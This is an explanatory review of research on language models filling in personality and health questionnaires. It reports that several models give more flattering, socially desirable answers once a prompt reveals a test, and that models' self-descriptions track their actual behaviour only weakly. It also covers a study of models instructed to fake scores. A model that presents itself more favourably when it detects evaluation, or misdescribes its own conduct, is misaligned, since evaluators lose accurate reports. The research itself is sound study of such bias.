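# Social desirability and a general evaluative factor in language models' personality self-reports

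## What happens when a language model fills in a personality questionnaire?

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, such as "Sympathize with others' feelings" or "Get upset easily", which people rate as accurate or inaccurate descriptions of themselves. Psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people, but researchers now also give them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models tend to describe themselves as kind, organised, outgoing, curious and calm, especially when the prompt makes clear that they are taking a personality test. Psychologists have long studied the same habit in people, which they call socially desirable responding. Researchers disagree about what it means in a language model. It may be an artefact of the questionnaires or a product of training. It may also mean that the five personality traits these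 models appear to have are really one scale from bad to good.

### From numbered answers to trait scores

Both statements above come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of questionnaire items. The respondent rates each one from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). "Sympathize with others' feelings" measures agreeableness, and "Get upset easily" measures neuroticism. Answering 5 to the first and 1 to the second raises a model's agreeableness score and lowers its neuroticism score.

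To get those answers, a researcher puts the instructions and one or more statements into a prompt. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model psychometrics*). The software either takes the most likely token or draws one at random, and if the token is a digit, a script records it. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) sent a 100-item questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 statements, with a new session for each batch. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) sent 300 statements one at a time, each in a fresh context. Batch size matters because one statement reveals much less about the questionnaire's purpose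 than twenty together.

Some items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement with them should lower the trait score. "Am not interested in other people's problems", for example, is a reverse-keyed item for agreeableness. Under the IPIP scoring rule, the score for such an item is six minus the answer, so a 1 becomes a 5 and a 2 becomes a 4. The scorer then adds up the item scores for each trait. Many papers divide this sum by the number of items to keep the trait score on the 1 to 5 scale.

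The 50-item IPIP form measures emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, so it reverse-keys "Get upset easily". The shorter Mini-IPIP6 measures neuroticism directly and scores the same statement forwards. Anyone comparing results across the two forms has to flip the sign of one set of scores first.

Agreeableness and neuroticism belong to the Big Five, the broad traits that psychologists most often use to summarise how people differ. Agreeableness covers kindness and sympathy, and neuroticism covers worry, low mood and vulnerability to stress. The other three are openness, which covers curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness, which covers order and diligence, and extraversion, which covers energy and sociability. Psychologists meant the five to be neutral descriptions, but Salecha and colleagues note that most Big Five questionnaires are evaluative, in that people prefer low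 neuroticism and high scores on the other four traits. A desirability skew is a shift in average scores towards these preferred results.

### Flattering answers and automatic agreement

Socially desirable responding means choosing answers because they make a good impression, while acquiescence means agreeing with statements regardless of their content. If agreement is always the flattering answer on a scale, both lead respondents to agree. Reverse-keyed items help distinguish the two because the flattering answer is to disagree. In the table below, two invented respondents rate four IPIP statements, with an arrow from each answer to its score.

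| Statement | Trait | Agrees with everything | Wants to look good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathize with others' feelings | agreeableness | 4 → 4 | 5 → 5 |
| Am not interested in other people's problems | agreeableness (reverse-keyed) | 4 → 2 | 1 → 5 |
| Get upset easily | neuroticism | 4 → 4 | 1 → 1 |
| Am relaxed most of the time | neuroticism (reverse-keyed) | 4 → 2 | 5 → 1 |

The flatterer gets 5 for agreeableness and 1 for neuroticism, but the yea-sayer averages 3 on both, the middle of the scale. This is why *The Self-Report Method*, Paulhus and Vazire's guide for researchers, describes a balanced key, with half the items reversed, as the standard protection against acquiescence.

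Real questionnaires often have unequal numbers of regular and reverse-keyed statements. On the 50-item IPIP form, eight of the ten emotional-stability statements are reverse-keyed, compared with four of the ten for agreeableness. A respondent who marks "Very Accurate" throughout scores 34 out of 50 for agreeableness but only 18 for emotional stability, and so appears rather neurotic. Yea-saying on this form therefore cannot produce the profile of someone both kind and calm.

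Somebody who really is considerate and calm, and who reports it accurately, also answers 5, 1, 1, 5. Reverse-keyed items help detect yea-saying, but they don't separate falsely flattering answers from accurate ones. Leising, Locke and colleagues (2016) argue that a positive self-description is biased only to the extent that the person's actual characteristics do not justify it. People's self-reports can be checked against the pooled ratings of others who know them well, and Paulhus and Vazire report correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6 for established Big Five scales. For language models the nearest equivalent is a record of behaviour, and Meyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' self-reports correlate only weakly with what the models do.

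Meyer and colleagues put the logic of reverse-keying into an equation. An answer *x* is

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the respondent's trait level, *k* is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, *b* is a lean towards high or low numbers whatever the statement, and *ε* is noise. To estimate *b*, average the raw answers to the forward items and to the reverse-keyed items, take half the sum of the two averages and subtract the midpoint. To estimate *θ*, take half the difference between the two averages and add the midpoint. On agreeableness, the yea-sayer in the table has *b* = 1 and *θ* = 3, while the flatterer has *b* = 0 and *θ* = 5. So flattery lands in the trait term. When Meyer and colleagues contrast "trait" with "bias", "trait" covers anything that depends on what the statement means, including a wish to look good.

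If respondents differ mainly in the trait, the equation implies a negative correlation between their averages on the forward and reverse-keyed items, because those who score high on one set score low on the other. If they differ mainly in their lean towards one end of the scale, the correlation is positive. The correlations for the five traits ran from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among 56 instruction-tuned models. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to the lean, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. The correlations among models stayed positive after excluding five that gave the same number to every statement.

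This is a problem for ranking models by agreeableness. It has less bearing on the desirability skew, because it concerns how models differ from one another rather than their average. Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so the term "acquiescence" describes only part of the pattern.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gives another reason not to assume that models agree too readily. Braun asked five models about legal texts, first as a neutral choice (is this clause valid or void?) and then as a yes/no question. In English, all five chose the negative answer more often in the yes/no form; for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the count rose from 1,265 to 2,145 out of 3,394. The models rejected the proposition more often in every yes/no wording, including "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", which is the reverse of acquiescence. Braun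 concludes that models favour the word "no" even where it signals agreement, as it does in that question, but the published counts do not support this. To match its neutral answers, GPT-4o should have answered "no" to the "disagree" questions 2,129 times, but it did so only 1,476 times, and the other four models also fell short. These were legal questions, though, and no clear pattern appeared in German or Polish.

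Salecha and colleagues tested whether a habit of agreeing with statements explains the skew in personality scores. They rewrote the questionnaire so that every statement was reverse-keyed, which should have moved openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness in the undesirable direction if agreeing were the whole explanation. The bias shrank by roughly half but remained. Some of the skew may depend on wording, but a habit of agreeing cannot account for all of it.

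### Why the answers do not reveal a motive

Delroy Paulhus's 1984 article *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* distinguished impression management, a deliberate effort to look good to an audience, from self-deception, a flattering picture that the respondent sincerely believes. Part of the evidence was that scores on the scales that best measured impression management rose most when respondents answered publicly rather than anonymously. The distinction can blur even in people, since, as Paulhus and Vazire point out, a pose repeated often enough can become part of an honest self-image. According to the Paulhus Lab's page on its *Socially Desirable Responding* research, measures of such responding still mix up style and content, so a high score may reflect a flattering style or real virtues.

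Models' answers also shift when the prompt reveals a personality test, but this is weak evidence of impression management. We already know that a person has a private opinion, which can differ from the public answer, and a reputation to protect. A language model's answer establishes neither. The model could be imitating how people answer such tests, answering as it was trained to do as a pleasant assistant, or doing something closer to strategy. Self-deception is no easier to show, since it requires a belief about oneself and an independent fact that contradicts it. *Personality testing of large language models* similarly acknowledges that we cannot be sure whether a model's answers come from self-reflection, from language processing without consciousness, or from chance.

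Ye and colleagues take a modest reading, treating a trait in a language model as a systematic pattern of responses and making no claim about an inner state. Even this reading does not make a model's score comparable with a person's. *Position* (2025), a paper against giving human tests to AI systems, argues that such comparisons need measurement invariance, meaning that each item relates to the underlying trait in the same way in both populations. There is obvious reason to doubt this, since the instructions on the 50-item IPIP form tell respondents to compare themselves with people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age, and a language model has no sex or age.

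### How a model comes by its answers

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and each stage could shape what the chatbot reports about itself. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in large amounts of text from books, articles and websites. It also learns how people write about themselves, and quite possibly how they answer personality tests, since the IPIP items are freely available online. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

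In instruction tuning, the developer trains the base model further to respond to requests, using a smaller collection of prompts paired with good answers, often written by people. The tuned model normally answers a question, whereas the base model may produce more questions.

In preference training, people (or another model used in their place) judge which of several answers is better, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Warm, careful and even-tempered answers plausibly win many of these comparisons, so this stage is an obvious possible cause of the skew. Ye and colleagues call all training after pretraining "post-training". Most public chatbots have been through it, and researchers mostly test these models.

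### Who counts as a respondent, and three separate claims

In a human study each person is one respondent, but with language models the researcher has to choose what to count as one respondent (the unit of analysis).

The unit of analysis can be a model, as in the study of 56 models by Meyer and colleagues. It can also be a repeated run of the same model. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports results from giving the Big Five Inventory 20 times to each of three OpenAI models. GPT-5 averaged 4.69 on conscientiousness with a standard deviation of 0.16, while the human comparison sample averaged 3.55 with a standard deviation of 0.73. GPT-5's standard deviation measures how much its answers vary from run to run, whereas the human one measures how much people differ from each other. Finally, the unit can be a persona, where the researcher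 has one model answer as different characters, such as a shy accountant and then a cheerful nurse. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) compared GPT-generated answers with those of 111 Italian students in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories*. They argue that such simulations must produce not only plausible scores but also a spread of scores and relations between traits that match human data.

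A report of a correlation between traits therefore needs to specify whether it was computed across models, personas, or runs of one model, because the three aren't interchangeable. A correlation across models reflects differences in how developers trained them. A correlation across personas may reflect only the model's stereotypes or the researcher's choice of characters. A correlation across runs of one model describes which random fluctuations occur together.

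Three claims about models' self-reports are easy to confuse. The first is that average scores are skewed towards the desirable end. The second is that trait scores rise and fall together, as they would if a general evaluative factor, a single good-versus-bad dimension, accounted for most of the correlation among them. The third is that changing one trait, through a prompt, further training or an edit to the model's internal activations, also changes the others.

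Models' average scores can be skewed toward desirable answers without the traits being correlated across models. Suppose every model adds one point to its agreeableness and takes one point off its neuroticism. The averages shift, but the correlation between the two traits stays the same because the differences between models haven't changed. Paulhus and Vazire make the same distinction for people. Survey researchers worry about a bias that everybody shares equally, while personality researchers worry mainly that some respondents have more of it than others. In *AI Psychometrics*, six English-language models had strikingly similar profiles on a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. When respondents differ so little, there is little variation from which to estimate a correlation, however flattering their shared profile is. Traits can also be correlated when the averages aren't skewed. If half of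 a sample were saintly personas and half were villainous ones, every trait could average 3, the midpoint of a five-point scale, while the traits correlated almost perfectly.

Correlations between traits across models also don't establish spillover, where changing one trait in a model changes others. If the developers who train hardest for warmth also train hardest for composure, warm models will tend to be composed, even if the two traits are unrelated within any single model. Editing a model's warmth could then leave its composure unchanged. Conversely, an edit could shift several traits together in one model even if those traits are uncorrelated across models and the model's scores started at the midpoint with no skew.

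Spillover can also come from the scoring. Paulhus and Vazire warn that acquiescence inflates the correlation between scales whose items mostly run in the same direction, and an edit can distort scores in a similar way. Suppose an edit meant to make a model more agreeable also makes it readier to agree with any statement. On the 50-item IPIP form, that side effect alone would make the model look more neurotic, because eight of the emotional-stability items are reverse-keyed.

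## How strongly do models skew toward a desirable profile once they recognize the test?

The main evidence comes from an experiment by Salecha and colleagues, published in *PNAS Nexus* in December 2024. They varied how many of the 100 IPIP statements a model saw in each session, from 1 to 20. If a model describes itself more favourably when it sees more statements at once, something besides the statement it is rating must be affecting its answers.

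The model received instructions similar to those given to people, plus a request to reply with exactly one number per statement. It rated all 100 statements at every batch size, so the choice of statements cannot explain a difference between large and small batches. Each result is an average of 30 trials.

GPT-4's scores shifted in the flattering direction when it answered questions in batches of 20 instead of one at a time. Its scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness rose by about 0.75 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and its neuroticism score fell by 0.85 points, from 2.87 to 2.02.

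Salecha and colleagues also expressed these shifts in standard deviations of people's scores. The four increases averaged 1.22 standard deviations and the fall in neuroticism was 1.10, for an average of 1.20 across the five traits. Neuroticism moved further in points but less in standard deviations because people differ more in neuroticism than in the other traits. A rise of 1.20 standard deviations would take an average person to about the 88th percentile. In Stanford HAI's interview *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Salecha compared the effect to talking with someone average who, five questions later, is in the 90th percentile for extraversion. The size of that change is about right, but GPT-4 shifted that far only when it was given questions in batches of twenty.

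The figure of 1.20 is the difference between GPT-4's answers under two ways of questioning it. Although the unit comes from human data, the figure doesn't measure how far GPT-4 is from the average person. We also can't infer from it which set of answers describes GPT-4 better.

### Results for eight models

To compare models, Salecha and colleagues used batches of 1 and batches of 10. The table gives the average shift across the five traits.

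| Model | Developer | Shift in points | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | 0.12 | 0.18 |

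The largest shift is almost six times the smallest. Salecha and colleagues conclude that larger and more recent models skew more. The two Llama models are the cleanest comparison for recency because both have 70 billion parameters, and the newer one shifted more than five times as far. Within the Claude 3 generation, the larger model, Opus, shifted about twice as far as Haiku. These are only two pairs, though, and developers change a lot between models.

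The table also averages absolute differences, which ignore direction, so random variation between runs pushes every figure above zero. This hardly matters for GPT-4 or Llama 3, but Llama 2's shift of 0.12 points is weak evidence of a skew on its own.

Salecha and colleagues report that they ran all the experiments between August 1 and December 1, 2023, but this cannot be true of every model in the table. The identifiers of the two Claude 3 models end in a date in February 2024, and Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024. Presumably the researchers added these models later and did not update the dates. This doesn't undermine the GPT-4 results, but it is unclear when they tested the newer models.

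### Identifying the test and being told about it

Salecha and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognize the type of questionnaire. Given five randomly chosen statements from the questionnaire, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified it as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. These figures don't show how often the models would mistake five statements from another type of questionnaire for a personality survey.

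According to Salecha and colleagues, models that identify the survey more reliably also seem to skew more. GPT-4 and Llama 3, the two strongest cases, fit this pattern well, but the rest fit it only loosely. PaLM 2 identified the survey more often than GPT-3.5 but shifted less (0.36 against 0.48 standard deviations). Claude 3 also identified it more than 90% of the time, yet Opus shifted by only 0.62 and Haiku by 0.29. Because there are so few models and they also differ in capability, the pattern is weak evidence of a link.

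Telling GPT-4 directly that it was completing a Big Five personality survey moved its answers towards the desirable end, even when the prompt contained only one statement. The shift was about as large as when the model was given five statements at a time without being told about the survey.

Salecha and colleagues also reworded the statements by hand and found a similar skew, so GPT-4's skew does not depend on the exact wording it may have seen in training. It made little difference whether the statements were in their original order, shuffled within each trait or completely random. The skew also appeared when they varied the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, from 0 to 1.2.

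Reverse-keying every statement roughly halved GPT-4's skew, from about 1.2 to 0.54 human standard deviations. With every statement forward-keyed, the skew was 1.15, about the same as with the usual mixture of forward- and reverse-keyed statements. If GPT-4 became more inclined to agree as batches grew, forward-keying every statement should have increased the skew on the four desirable traits. The reversed statements contained negations, so part of the reduction may come from how GPT-4 handles words like "not" rather than from a tendency to agree.

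### Does recognition cause the skew?

Salecha and colleagues write that the mechanism seems to be the models' implicit awareness of being evaluated. Their co-author Johannes Eichstaedt was more confident in the Stanford HAI interview, saying that the models "catch on" and that the experiment with the announced test had confirmed it. The evidence supports part of this explanation, which is that a batch of statements reveals the test and the model gives more flattering answers because it has recognised it.

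The identification results show that GPT-4 can name the type of survey when asked. In the main experiment, it was not asked to do so and returned only a string of digits. We therefore don't know whether it identified the survey while answering or, if it did, whether that changed its answers.

Larger batches could also make answers more flattering without the model recognising a test, because each answer becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. If GPT-4 has just given itself a 5 for sympathy, a flattering answer about tidiness continues the pattern. Shuffling the statements doesn't remove this problem, because most answers still follow other answers. The neighbouring statements themselves could affect the answers too, for example by making the prompt sound more like a clinical form or a job application.

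The best reply to these objections comes from the prompts that announced the test. GPT-4's answers shifted even when such a prompt contained a single statement, with no earlier answers or neighbouring statements. This is strong evidence that information about the test can cause some of the skew without one answer influencing another in GPT-4, the model for which Salecha and colleagues plot the result.

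The announcement's effect is weaker evidence about what happens in an ordinary batch. It was roughly equal to the effect of five questions, but GPT-4's shift kept growing with more questions, from 1.06 standard deviations at ten to 1.20 at twenty. Recognition had little room to improve by then, since GPT-4 could already identify the survey more than nine times out of ten from five statements. An obvious possible explanation for the remaining growth is that earlier answers influenced later ones.

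Besides revealing that a test is under way, the announcement may lead the model to answer as something that has a personality. Without it, GPT-4 might treat "Get upset easily" as a question that doesn't really apply to software, and choose the middle option. Its neuroticism score of 2.87 in batches of one fits this explanation, since it is close to the midpoint of 3. If this is right, the announcement removes a reason for neutral answers, and GPT-4 then describes itself as it would in any setting where it treats the question as applying to itself. The skew would then owe little to the presence of an evaluator. This conjecture is easy to check by counting how often GPT-4 answered "3" at each batch size, because Salecha and colleagues have posted the full conversations.

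GPT-4's neuroticism score moved away from the human average, to 2.02, which suggests that it wasn't imitating average people. The human average was 3.04 in the sample used by *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, though on a different Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4 could still have been imitating people who are trying to look good, such as job applicants, and this would produce the same scores as trying to look good itself.

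The posted conversations could also show whether GPT-4's earlier answers cause the skew. When GPT-4 gives the first answer in a batch of twenty, it has read all the statements but hasn't written any answers. Earlier answers are probably responsible if the skew grows from the first answer to the twentieth, but they can't be if the first answers are as skewed as the later ones.

### A follow-up with health questionnaires

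The closest follow-up, *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026), kept the comparison between isolated and combined questions but replaced the personality test with questionnaires on anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle. In April 2025, O'Malley asked four OpenAI models to answer as a random member of the public. Each model completed each questionnaire 100 times with every question in a separate prompt and 100 times with all the questions together.

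The table shows average scores for the separate questions before the arrow and for the full questionnaire after it. Lower scores are better on the first three questionnaires and worse on the lifestyle one. The last column gives published averages for people.

| Questionnaire (maximum) | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (21) | 15.8 → 7.7 | 13.0 → 7.6 | 14.1 → 8.5 | 13.3 → 10.1 | about 3 |
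| Depression (27) | 17.5 → 5.6 | 13.5 → 7.3 | 14.6 → 8.7 | 13.5 → 11.2 | about 3 |
| Alcohol use (40) | 2.5 → 5.2 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 13.1 → 10.3 | 11.7 → 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Lifestyle (100) | 61.6 → 75.2 | 64.4 → 72.6 | 60.9 → 72.8 | 59.6 → 70.8 | 73.9 |

The full questionnaire produced significantly healthier answers in 14 of the 16 combinations, with shifts of about 0.7 to 3.4 human standard deviations. The two exceptions both concern alcohol. GPT-4o's answers barely changed, and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when it saw all the questions.

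On anxiety, depression and lifestyle, the full questionnaire brought every model closer to the human average, so the separate questions did not necessarily give the more accurate picture. They produced moderate to severe anxiety, which is not typical of a random member of the public. The human figures come from particular samples, so O'Malley uses them only for orientation, but the gap on anxiety and depression is too big for that to matter much. In the personality experiment, however, GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from near the human average to well below it. A tendency to give more realistic answers in context could explain the health results but not this fall. A tendency to give more desirable answers fits both, apart from the reversal on alcohol.

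The models were also describing an imaginary person here. If their answers still became more favourable, the effect is broader than presenting oneself well to an evaluator.

O'Malley cautions that recognition may not be the only cause. The full questionnaire is easier to recognise, but it is also longer, it may encourage a more clinical style of answer, and its mix of questions may pull answers towards the middle of the scale. The separate anxiety and depression questions already produced answers around or above the middle, so some of those scores may reflect a habit of choosing a middle option when there is no context. The alcohol scores don't fit this explanation, because none of the four models started near the midpoint of 20. O'Malley places the o1 models well above that midpoint, but their scores of 12 or 13 out of 40 are well below it.

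O'Malley proposes separating these possibilities by hiding the real questions among neutral filler questions, or by keeping the prompt's length fixed while stating or concealing its purpose. For now, he considers the announced-test result of Salecha and colleagues the best reason to favour recognition. But that result came from a different questionnaire and an older model, and he did not repeat it with his own.

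### Studies that vary the audience or hide the purpose

A model trying to manage its reputation should answer differently depending on who will see its answers. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for this and 29 other biases in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They used 16 statements from the Marlowe-Crowne scale, a questionnaire of claims that sound good but are true of few people, such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". In one version of the prompt, they told the model that its answer would stay confidential. In the other, they told it that the answer would be public and that people could link it to the model.

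The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that publicity makes no difference and positive values mean more desirable answers in public. GPT-4o scored 0.09, compared with 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number mentioned earlier in the prompt. Across all 20 models, social desirability ranked 23rd out of 30.

This suggests that GPT-4o doesn't adjust its answers much for an audience, which Paulhus took as a sign of impression management in people. Its answers could still be skewed, because a model that claims in both versions that it always admits its mistakes scores 0, however implausible the claim. The nature of the test may also be clear from the statements alone, in which case a promise of confidentiality would make little difference.

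Another way to look for the effect of recognition is to disguise the test. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, October 2026) does this for prejudice rather than personality. It uses short descriptions of people in which several attributes vary at once, such as nationality, religion, job and gender. One task asks how close the respondent could feel to the person described, with answers ranging from someone who should not come to Germany to a member of the family. Social scientists use such descriptions because they make it harder for respondents to see that the study is about prejudice, which reduces socially desirable answers.

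Weeber and colleagues gave each of four sets of descriptions to roughly 500 people and to eleven openly available models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. People rated Muslims and people from mainly Muslim countries as more distant. Some models showed the reverse pattern, rating people from Syria better than people from Poland or Ukraine. Yet negative biases against marginalised groups persisted in tasks that measured them less explicitly. Weeber and colleagues conclude that disguising what the test measures, which works on people, does not work on models, especially instruction-tuned ones.

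Their explanation is that the mere mention of a marginalised group triggers answers that the model learned in later training. If so, the content of a question can be enough to produce a desirable answer, even if the model doesn't identify a test. The models may also have recognised the descriptions as a test of prejudice despite the disguise, and the study has no measure of recognition that would rule this out. The study also doesn't involve self-description, so it can only suggest what might happen with a personality test. Still, it is a reason to doubt that hiding a questionnaire's purpose would remove the skew.

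### What is known about newer models

All eight models in the original comparison are now old. Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment, with batches of different sizes and an announced test, on models released since 2025. There is better information about how well newer models understand personality tests and how favourably they describe themselves.

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires covering personality, values, moral views and "dark" traits such as narcissism. They asked each model which trait a statement measures. The models averaged 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing among five traits would give 0.2. GPT-5 scored 1.00 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98.

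Han and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the questionnaires were in the training data. That is quite likely, but sorting statements is weak evidence for it, because the prompt listed the possible traits and anyone who understands the words can match "sympathise" with agreeableness. The models recalled the actual wording much less reliably. When Han and colleagues removed the most important word from a statement, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, although GPT-5 reached 79%. This agrees with the finding that rewording the statements did not reduce GPT-4's skew, since a model can tell what a statement is about without having memorised it.

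Han and colleagues then gave the models a target score and asked for the answer that would produce it. GPT-5 missed by an average of 0.10 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.47, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73. GPT-4o missed by 0.77 even though it was nearly perfect at matching statements to traits, so a model may understand a questionnaire well and still be poor at steering its score. GPT-5 can do both, so it could deliberately present a flattering profile, but this isn't evidence that it does so unasked. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) reports large effects on rating scales when nine models were instructed to fake their answers, which also isn't evidence that models fake without being asked.

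For newer models, *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* provides self-reported scores from three generations of OpenAI models. The table below converts these scores into distances from the human average, in human standard deviations.

| Trait | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.91 | +1.06 | +1.08 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.70 | +0.78 | +1.56 |
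| Extraversion | +0.67 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Agreeableness | +0.81 | +0.85 | +0.85 |
| Neuroticism | −1.23 | −1.20 | −1.06 |

GPT-5 describes itself as much more conscientious and open than the average person, and as kinder and calmer, but not as more outgoing. GPT-4o doesn't describe itself as more outgoing either, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo did. So the skew was still there in 2025, but it no longer covered all five traits, at least in this family of models.

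If we count distances from the human average as positive in the desirable direction, their mean is roughly the same across models, at 0.86 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.77 for GPT-4o and 0.89 for GPT-5. This is compatible with the finding that newer models shift more between small and large batches, because that finding concerns the change between two conditions rather than the distance from the human average. It therefore doesn't imply that each new model describes itself more flatteringly than the last.

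*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) includes more recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers, and presented each item 30 times per model, each time in a fresh conversation. The answers were stable from run to run, and many of them formed a broad picture of a good assistant that adapts to the user and engages with the request. The models therefore did not need to see the rest of the questionnaire to describe themselves coherently. However, a single item with a rating scale may be enough to show that the question comes from a survey, and Contreras did not test whether the models recognised this.

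Contreras also checked the self-descriptions against behaviour by having 151 people rate samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests. Models that described themselves as better assistants received only slightly better ratings (r = 0.18), and the average correlation across all five scales was 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded than average. The ratings were noisy, but they were reliable enough that accurate self-descriptions would have produced correlations of 0.55 or more.

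These correlations show that self-reports are a poor guide to which model is the better assistant. They can't be used to determine whether the models as a group exaggerate, because flattery that all of them share doesn't affect a correlation. The question format also seems to matter. When Contreras replaced the rating scales with short scenarios about the same tendencies, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the scales.

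## Does post-training cause the skew?

The usual explanation is that preference training rewards patient, friendly replies. Few of the replies that raters compare are about the model's own character, so the explanation also requires that, after enough of this training, the model tends to continue any text as a kind and composed speaker would. Such a speaker would most likely answer 5 to the item "Sympathize with others' feelings".

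It is not clear that raters reward warmth. According to *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), developers select post-training data for the helpful, polished and structured replies that raters like, but a reply can have these qualities without being warm.

The skew has at least three rival explanations. It may come from pretraining, since people often describe themselves favourably in profiles and application letters. The self-reports may be accurate, if training has made the model considerate and even-tempered in conversation. Or post-training may make the model better at recognising a test, and so lead it to give flattering answers. These explanations make different predictions about the skew before, during and after post-training.

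| Explanation | Base model | Tuned version | Successive checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for pleasant replies | little skew | clear skew | skew grows mainly in preference training |
| Flattering pretraining text | skew already present | similar skew | skew grows in pretraining, then levels off |
| Accurate report of a trained role | no assistant role to report | skew only where conduct has changed too | self-report and conduct change together |
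| Better recognition of tests | little skew if it recognises tests poorly | skew mainly when the prompt reveals a test | skew grows with recognition |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Salecha and colleagues found that newer models shift more, which fits both the reward explanation and the recognition explanation.

### Self-reports before and after tuning

A base model and its tuned version share the same pretraining, so any real difference between their answers comes either from post-training or from how the researcher questioned them. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six such pairs: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. Each model rated every statement in the Big Five Inventory 27 times, one statement at a time, under varying instructions and temperatures. The tuned models described themselves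 as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Extraversion and conscientiousness showed no clear difference.

The size of the effect is harder to state. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts from the trait scores whether a model has been tuned. The coefficients were 1.48 for openness, 0.74 for agreeableness and −1.20 for neuroticism. These are changes in log-odds, so a rise of one standard deviation in openness multiplies the odds that the answers came from a tuned model by about 4.4, if the other scores stay the same. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the coefficients as gaps in standard deviations, which would make tuned models about 1.5 standard deviations more open, but the coefficients don't measure how far apart the averages are. The confidence interval for agreeableness, 0.03 to 1.44, barely excludes zero, and six pairs is a small sample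 even if each model answers many times.

Base models are also bad at filling in questionnaires. A model that picks digits at random averages 3 on every trait, which looks like a neutral personality. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (Cadei and Internò, 2025) collects published scores in which GPT-NeoX 20B, a base model, gets 3.01 for conscientiousness, 3.05 for extraversion, 3.02 for agreeableness and 2.98 for neuroticism. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 gave more reliable and valid profiles than the 70-billion-parameter base model. Some of the difference between base and tuned models may therefore arise because tuning teaches a model to answer coherently, which reveals a profile that noise had hidden.

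The prompts differed as well. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues ended the base models' prompt with "My rating is", a sensible way to get a digit out of a base model, but used a separate prompt for the tuned models, so training was not the only thing that changed.

### Choices in everyday situations

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) avoided self-ratings in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* Their test, TRAIT, has 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. In one, somebody who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful, and asks what to do. Each question has four options, two expressing a high level of the trait being tested and two a low level. Scores run from 0 to 100, and choosing at random would give 50. The table shows five pairs of models from their results, with the base model's score before the arrow and the tuned version's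 after it. Each score is an average over three prompts.

| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69 → 60 | 76 → 82 | 55 → 47 | 53 → 76 | 34 → 39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75 → 58 | 86 → 89 | 48 → 35 | 72 → 77 | 22 → 36 |
| Mistral 7B | 71 → 49 | 86 → 88 | 41 → 32 | 74 → 72 | 18 → 36 |
| OLMo 7B | 57 → 62 | 60 → 87 | 56 → 45 | 56 → 67 | 40 → 33 |
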